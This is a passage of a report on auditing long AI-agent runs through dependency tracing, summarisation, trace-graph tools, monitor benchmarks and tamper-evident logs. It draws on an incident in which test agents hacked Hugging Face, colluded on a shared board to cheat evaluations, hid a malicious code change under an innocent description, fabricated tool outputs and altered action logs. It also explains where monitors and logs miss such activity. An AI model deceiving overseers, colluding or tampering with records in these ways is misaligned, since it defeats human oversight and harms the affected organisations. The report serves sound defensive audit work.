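An auditor could manually check all 15 pairs of steps in the invoice run. A run of 5,000 steps has about 12.5 million pairs, and a serious incident may involve hundreds of runs that affected one another.

### What one investigation required

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both independent research organisations, later spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining how the agents had behaved (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

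According to METR (2026), OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but the agents exchanged messages on an improvised board. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026) reports that the investigators' material included more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. The three investigators could not read all of it in six days, so they relied heavily on language models. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes their cost estimate of about $400,000 in tokens, which works out to roughly $300 per transcript.

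The records were incomplete at first. The investigators had planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a fuller set of transcripts in mid-August. Nearly all the data still came from a single week, 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt notes in his summary of the findings (2026) that agents had used such boards since May and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

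The investigators couldn't replay most of the activity either. About 95 per cent of it came from an internal model that OpenAI had since deactivated, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to that model.

Many of the important links also ran between agents. Greenblatt describes one agent's discovery that hundreds of others were using within hours. In each of their traces, the discovery would appear only as a message that the agent had read. To find its origin, an auditor has to treat the board as shared storage and match each read to an earlier write, as with S5 and S4 in the invoice run. Without a record of who read what, each of the 70,000 messages and files could have reached any of the other 1,199 agents, which gives about 84 million possible links.

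### How missed links add up

Suppose an auditor wants to follow a piece of information along a path with n links, each passing through a model step. If the auditor's method misses each link with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that it breaks the path somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Miss rate per link | 5 links | 20 links | 50 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
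| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |

A forward search loses everything after the first link it misses. If it misses 5 per cent of links, it follows about 12 links of a 20-link path on average.

A dependency path can have far fewer links than the run has steps. In the ordinary agent loop, the email from S1 stays in the context, so a payment 300 steps later may depend on it through a single model step. Paths get longer when information is rewritten, such as when the agent writes a note or a message to another agent, or when the harness compacts the history. Methods that compare texts are also most likely to fail at these points, as NeuroTaint did with content that an agent had paraphrased several times.

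Misses are unlikely to be independent in practice. Without that assumption, the auditor knows only that

max pᵢ ≤ P(path broken) ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ,

where pᵢ is the miss rate of link i. For 20 links with a miss rate of 1 per cent each, the probability lies somewhere between 1 and 20 per cent. At 5 per cent each, the upper limit is 100 per cent and tells the auditor nothing. A method that fails to recognise one kind of rewording will probably fail every time it occurs. That would break fewer paths overall, but it would break all the paths that use that rewording.

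To keep the probability of a broken path below 5 per cent without assuming that misses are independent, the auditor would need a miss rate of at most 0.25 per cent on each of the 20 links. Calibrating a method like Sightline to that rate would take at least 399 separate groups of labelled calls, compared with 99 for a rate of 1 per cent.

Reporting more links means missing fewer real ones, but the false links quickly make the graph useless. If a method wrongly links 1 per cent of the unconnected pairs in a run of 1,000 steps, it creates as many as 5,000 false links, or about five per step. A forward search from the first step would then reach nearly half the run on average, even if nothing depended on that step. Conservative merging is the extreme case. If an agent reads a stranger's email at step 10 of 5,000, label creep marks all 4,990 later steps as untrusted.

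### Summarising in layers

An auditor can also shorten the trace of a long run by summarising it in stages. The auditor divides the trace into stretches, a language model summarises each one, and the model then summarises groups of those summaries. With stretches of 50 steps and groups of ten summaries, a run of 5,000 steps produces 100 summaries, then 10, then one.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic applied hierarchical summarization after it gave its model Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024. Some harms are visible only across many interactions. For example, a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or defrauding its advertisers, and a single click looks the same in both cases. The researchers call the technique promising but describe it as early research.

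Layered summaries are well suited to finding a repeated pattern, because it appears in many of the lower summaries. They are less suited to tracing dependencies, where the decisive fact may occur only once. A model might summarise the invoice run like this:

| Layer | Steps | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S1–S4 | Confirmed that Orchard is an approved vendor, paid its March invoice of 4,200 and saved a note. |
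| 1 | S5–S6 | Read the note and sent the monthly report. |
| 2 | S1–S6 | Paid the invoice and reported it. |

Every sentence is true, but the first layer of summaries omits the account number and its source. The run with the forged email could produce identical summaries. There was little reason to include the number, since it becomes important only when Orchard complains that no money has arrived.

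Even a fact that seems worth keeping can be lost at any layer. If each layer independently keeps it with probability 0.9, it gets through three layers 73 per cent of the time. Formal tool summaries don't have this problem, because the fixed rule for combining them keeps every connection from input to output that they record.

An auditor could reduce the loss by requiring the first layer to list, for each payment, the earlier results in which each argument appears. The genuine run would then give "4,200 (S1) to account 7731 (S1, S2)", and the forged run "4,200 (S1) to account 7731 (S1 only)". A text search can fill in the step numbers without a model's judgement. However, someone must decide in advance which arguments to preserve, and the list omits implicit dependencies such as the one on the status "approved".

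A summary can also mislead when it includes the relevant event. In the Hugging Face investigation, one agent had submitted a malicious change to a private code repository under an innocent description. The model that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second model to review the summary, it replied that the summary might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents had approved the change. This account comes from a footnote to the report, which a reader quotes in the LessWrong discussion. The investigators found no specific evidence that either model had played down the behaviour on purpose.

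Most of the analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself produced roughly 5 per cent of the activity. A second model's review is less useful if that model has the same tendencies as the first. Another company's model might make different mistakes, but its errors may not be independent either.

### Working back from a claim

An auditor who starts from a claim in the agent's final answer can ignore most of a long run. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that records a session with a coding agent and connects each claim to the work behind it. The tool builds a three-layer graph. The bottom layer contains the original records of messages, calls and results. The middle layer groups these records into units, such as a command and its output, with separate entries for files, tables and plots. The top layer groups the units into phases, such as inspecting the data or checking the result.

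Each item in the upper layers links to the records beneath it, so a reader can always return to the original text, unlike with a prose summary. The graph also distinguishes several relations between items. A step may *use* or *produce* a file, a result may *inform* a later decision or *support* a claim, and a later test may *check* a change. If the invoice agent never compared the two account numbers, the graph should have no "checked by" link from the account number to the vendor record.

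Ordinary software extracts the records, but a language model decides how to group them and which links to draw. Kim and colleagues warn that the model's choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and they describe the graph as an aid to review, not a source of truth. The interface also shows how the tool built the graph, which can help a reviewer distinguish the agent's mistakes from the tool's.

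LEDGER was tried on two Codex sessions with GPT-5.5. In one, the agent cleaned hourly air-quality measurements and described the typical daily pattern. Its script failed at first because an optional software package was missing. The graph connected the final claim to the plot and tables, and from there to the failed script, the repair and the successful second attempt.

In the other session, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handled missing nodes, added a safeguard and wrote another test. The finished code shows only one function, but the graph shows which test covered which part of it, so a reader can see how much of the claim "all tests pass" each test supports.

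These examples show what a reviewer can do with a good graph. Kim and colleagues did not measure how many links were correct or whether reviewers found more mistakes with the tool than without it. They propose building the graph repeatedly from the same session to see whether it changes.

A search that starts from claims can also miss harmful steps that no claim depends on. If the invoice agent had sent a copy of the vendor records to a stranger, nothing in the monthly report would depend on that step, so the search would not reach it. The auditor therefore needs to search forward from sensitive sources as well as backward from claims. *TRACE* (2026), a method for compressing long runs before judging their safety, addresses runs in which a harmful intermediate step precedes a harmless-looking final answer.

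### Reconstructing and comparing several runs

LEDGER records a session as it happens. AgentTrails, the software presented in *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), instead works from finished logs and needs no recorder in the agent. It collects identifiers, file names, web addresses and similar values from each result. If a later call refers to one of these values, the software links that call to the earlier result.

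An index makes this feasible for longer runs because the software can look up each argument instead of comparing every pair of steps. The software stores weaker matches, such as shared search terms or column names, only as candidates. A language model may then propose changes to the graph, but the software rejects any that refer to a missing item or would make a step depend on a later one. An auditor can still tell the exact matches, the candidates and the model's changes apart. Even an exact match wouldn't show which copy of 7731 the invoice agent had used.

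AgentTrails can also combine graphs from several runs of similar tasks. It compares two calls on features such as the tool's name, the structure of its inputs and outputs, and the steps that led to it. The similarity score is

S = Σ wₘsₘ,

where sₘ is the similarity on feature m, between 0 and 1, and the weights wₘ add up to 1. The software merges similar calls into one node and counts how many runs contain each link.

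This could help the company find the forged invoice. Suppose 50 runs each pay a supplier. In 49 of them, the account number in the payment matches the vendor record, and in one it matches only an email. The combined graph would show that one run lacks the link to the vendor record, and an auditor could then examine that run. But unusual behaviour is a useful warning only when most runs are sound. In the Hugging Face incident, about 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack, so the harmful behaviour was not unusual.

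Wu and colleagues demonstrated AgentTrails on a physics problem about a hypothetical hydrogen atom and on a gene-analysis task. For the physics problem, the graph showed several quantities feeding into one constant, which the agent used in two further calculations before reaching the answer. For the gene analysis, they compared the three highest-scoring runs. The best one went directly from the data to the result, while the other two contained detours.

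To measure accuracy, they marked 234 correct links by hand in 10 traces. They call the preliminary results promising but give no figures, and they have not tested the software on very long traces or large collections. The combined graph matches similar steps in different runs but does not trace information from one run to another, so an auditor of the Hugging Face incident would still have had to connect the messages that agents wrote with those that other agents read.

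### How well models judge a whole trace

If a language model could reliably judge from a trace whether something had gone wrong, an auditor could reconstruct only the suspicious cases in detail. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general-purpose models and 7 specialised guardrails on more than 1,000 traces.

Each trace was a copy of a successful run from an existing benchmark of tool use, with one fault added. A program checked where a fault would be plausible, inserted it and cut off the trace at that point, so the correct answer was known without asking people or another model. The 12 types of fault included instructions hidden in a tool's result, leaked passwords, invented arguments and misleading tool descriptions.

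The table shows the best result for each way of asking the question. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on unsafe traces and the accuracy on harmless ones.

| Choice given to the model | Best model | Unsafe traces | Harmless traces | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe, without definitions | gpt-oss-120b | 53.5% | 65.2% | 59.3% |
| Safe or unsafe, with definitions | gpt-oss-120b | 68.9% | 56.7% | 62.8% |
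| Harmless or one of four groups of faults | Qwen3-14B | 83.2% | 84.0% | 83.6% |
| Harmless or one of 12 faults | Qwen3-14B | 51.9% | 67.9% | 59.9% |

Most of the averages for unsafe traces appear to include the harmless traces by mistake. Recalculating them from the separate fault types raises the best result on the second question only from 62.8 to 63.3 per cent.

On the two simple safe-or-unsafe questions, many general-purpose models called almost everything unsafe, whereas several guardrails called almost everything safe. Asking for the group of fault instead helped some models greatly. Qwen3-14B wrongly flagged 90 per cent of harmless traces when choosing between safe and unsafe with definitions, but only 16 per cent when choosing a group. However, the four models that scored above 60 per cent with groups were all from the Qwen3 family, and the score of gpt-oss-120b fell from 62.8 to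 47.1 per cent. An auditor should therefore test a question on the model that will answer it.

Even the best result had a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent, which would create a lot of work in a large audit. If all 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation had been harmless, about 209 would have been flagged at that rate. The study used small versions of commercial models, such as GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, so larger ones may do better.

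The best models recognised nearly every call to a nonexistent tool, which leaves an obvious mismatch in the record. Invented argument values were harder to notice, because the model has to establish that the value appears nowhere earlier in the trace, which is a question about dependencies. With definitions, gpt-oss-120b flagged only 18 per cent of these cases. Qwen3-14B assigned 93 per cent of them to the right group but identified the exact fault in only 20 per cent. A rule that searches earlier results, like the one in *trajectory-judge*, would catch many invented values. None of the 12 fault types covers a value copied from the wrong source, like the forged account number.

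Chen and colleagues also looked for abilities that predicted a model's score. The score had a correlation of 0.80 with a test of finding false statements in text generated from structured data, 0.63 with a programming test, and only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. They conclude that understanding structured records matters more for this task than ordinary safety training.

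The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive but limited. If the correlations are based on 13 models, the 95 per cent intervals run from about 0.45 to 0.94 for the structured-data test and from −0.52 to 0.58 for jailbreaks. Resistance to jailbreaks could therefore still be moderately correlated with the score.

Accuracy didn't fall as traces grew longer, and it was higher for traces with 15 or more steps than for those with about five. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because tool descriptions make up a smaller share of a longer trace, and the agent's actions a larger share. But they compared different traces, not the same trace at different lengths, so other differences could explain the result. It also may not hold for runs of several thousand steps, which are far longer than 15.

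### Watching a sequence as it happens

An operator can monitor sequences of actions while the agents are running, and may be able to stop them before they do much harm. But monitoring didn't alert OpenAI in time when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not aware of the attack while it was happening.

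The simplest design runs a monitor after every step and gives it only the most recent steps. For a run of 5,000 steps and a window of 50, the monitor reads about 250,000 steps in total, counting repeats. If it reads the whole history each time, the total is about 12.5 million. The shorter window saves a lot of computation, but the monitor can't see anything that happened before the window.

The cause of a harmful action may lie many steps earlier. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) deliberately includes cases in which a tool description, a stored state or an earlier observation introduces a risk that becomes critical only at a later, sensitive action. If a forged email read at step 3 leads an agent to make a payment at step 400, the payment will look ordinary to a monitor that covers only the last 50 steps.

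The monitor can carry some information forward instead. Labels are compact but spread to later steps, and a running summary takes more space and may omit the account number. For a small set of important values, such as account numbers and recipients, the monitor could store every place where each value has appeared. It could then compare the payment with the vendor record without rereading the steps between them, although it would still miss most implicit dependencies.

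Monitoring each agent separately isn't enough when agents cooperate. One participant in the LessWrong discussion worries that coordination may not be obvious in any single transcript, and that the employee who receives the alerts may be responsible for hundreds or thousands of agents. A monitor would have to track shared storage across agents, including storage that nobody intended them to use for communication.

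### What a log can and cannot prove

All these methods assume that the trace is a faithful record. A *tamper-evident log* protects it against later changes. The logging software computes a short code, called a hash, from each record rᵢ and the previous code:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ).

The function H makes it practically impossible to find a different record that produces the same code, so if someone later edits, removes or reorders records, the codes no longer match. The auditor must have received the latest code through a separate route, because anyone who controls the whole log could otherwise change a record and recompute every code after it.

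A matching code proves that nobody has altered the records since the software added them, but not that the software recorded everything. If the agent made a payment through a connection that the logger didn't cover, the payment never entered the chain, and every code still matches. Kim and colleagues note that the hooks LEDGER uses to observe Codex may not capture every kind of tool call. They therefore also keep a copy of the full transcript and flag any missing or unfamiliar entries.

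An unaltered record can still be false, because a tamper-evident log preserves false entries too. Greenblatt reports that more than 96 of the transcripts, over 7 per cent, contained false tool outputs that agents had deliberately produced. The ones that the investigators saw were easy-to-notice tests.

Agents also altered some action logs they could reach. The investigators' transcripts came from a different source, and the investigators saw no successful change to that source in the period they examined. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that security controls must be independent of one another. For an audit, that means at least keeping the log where the agent cannot write to it.

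An auditor needs a second account of the same events to look for missing records. The company can compare the invoice agent's trace with its bank statement to find payments missing from the trace. It can also route every call through one gateway that logs each call before forwarding it. Both checks depend on someone other than the agent keeping reliable records, and the gateway works only if the agent has no other connection to the tool.

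Steps that only read data are harder to check because they don't appear on a bank statement. Suppose the harness had failed to record S1. The payment would still match the bank's records, and the auditor would find account 7731 only in the vendor record, with no reason to suspect that an email had also contained it. The only clue would be the amount, 4,200, which would appear in the payment but not in any earlier result.
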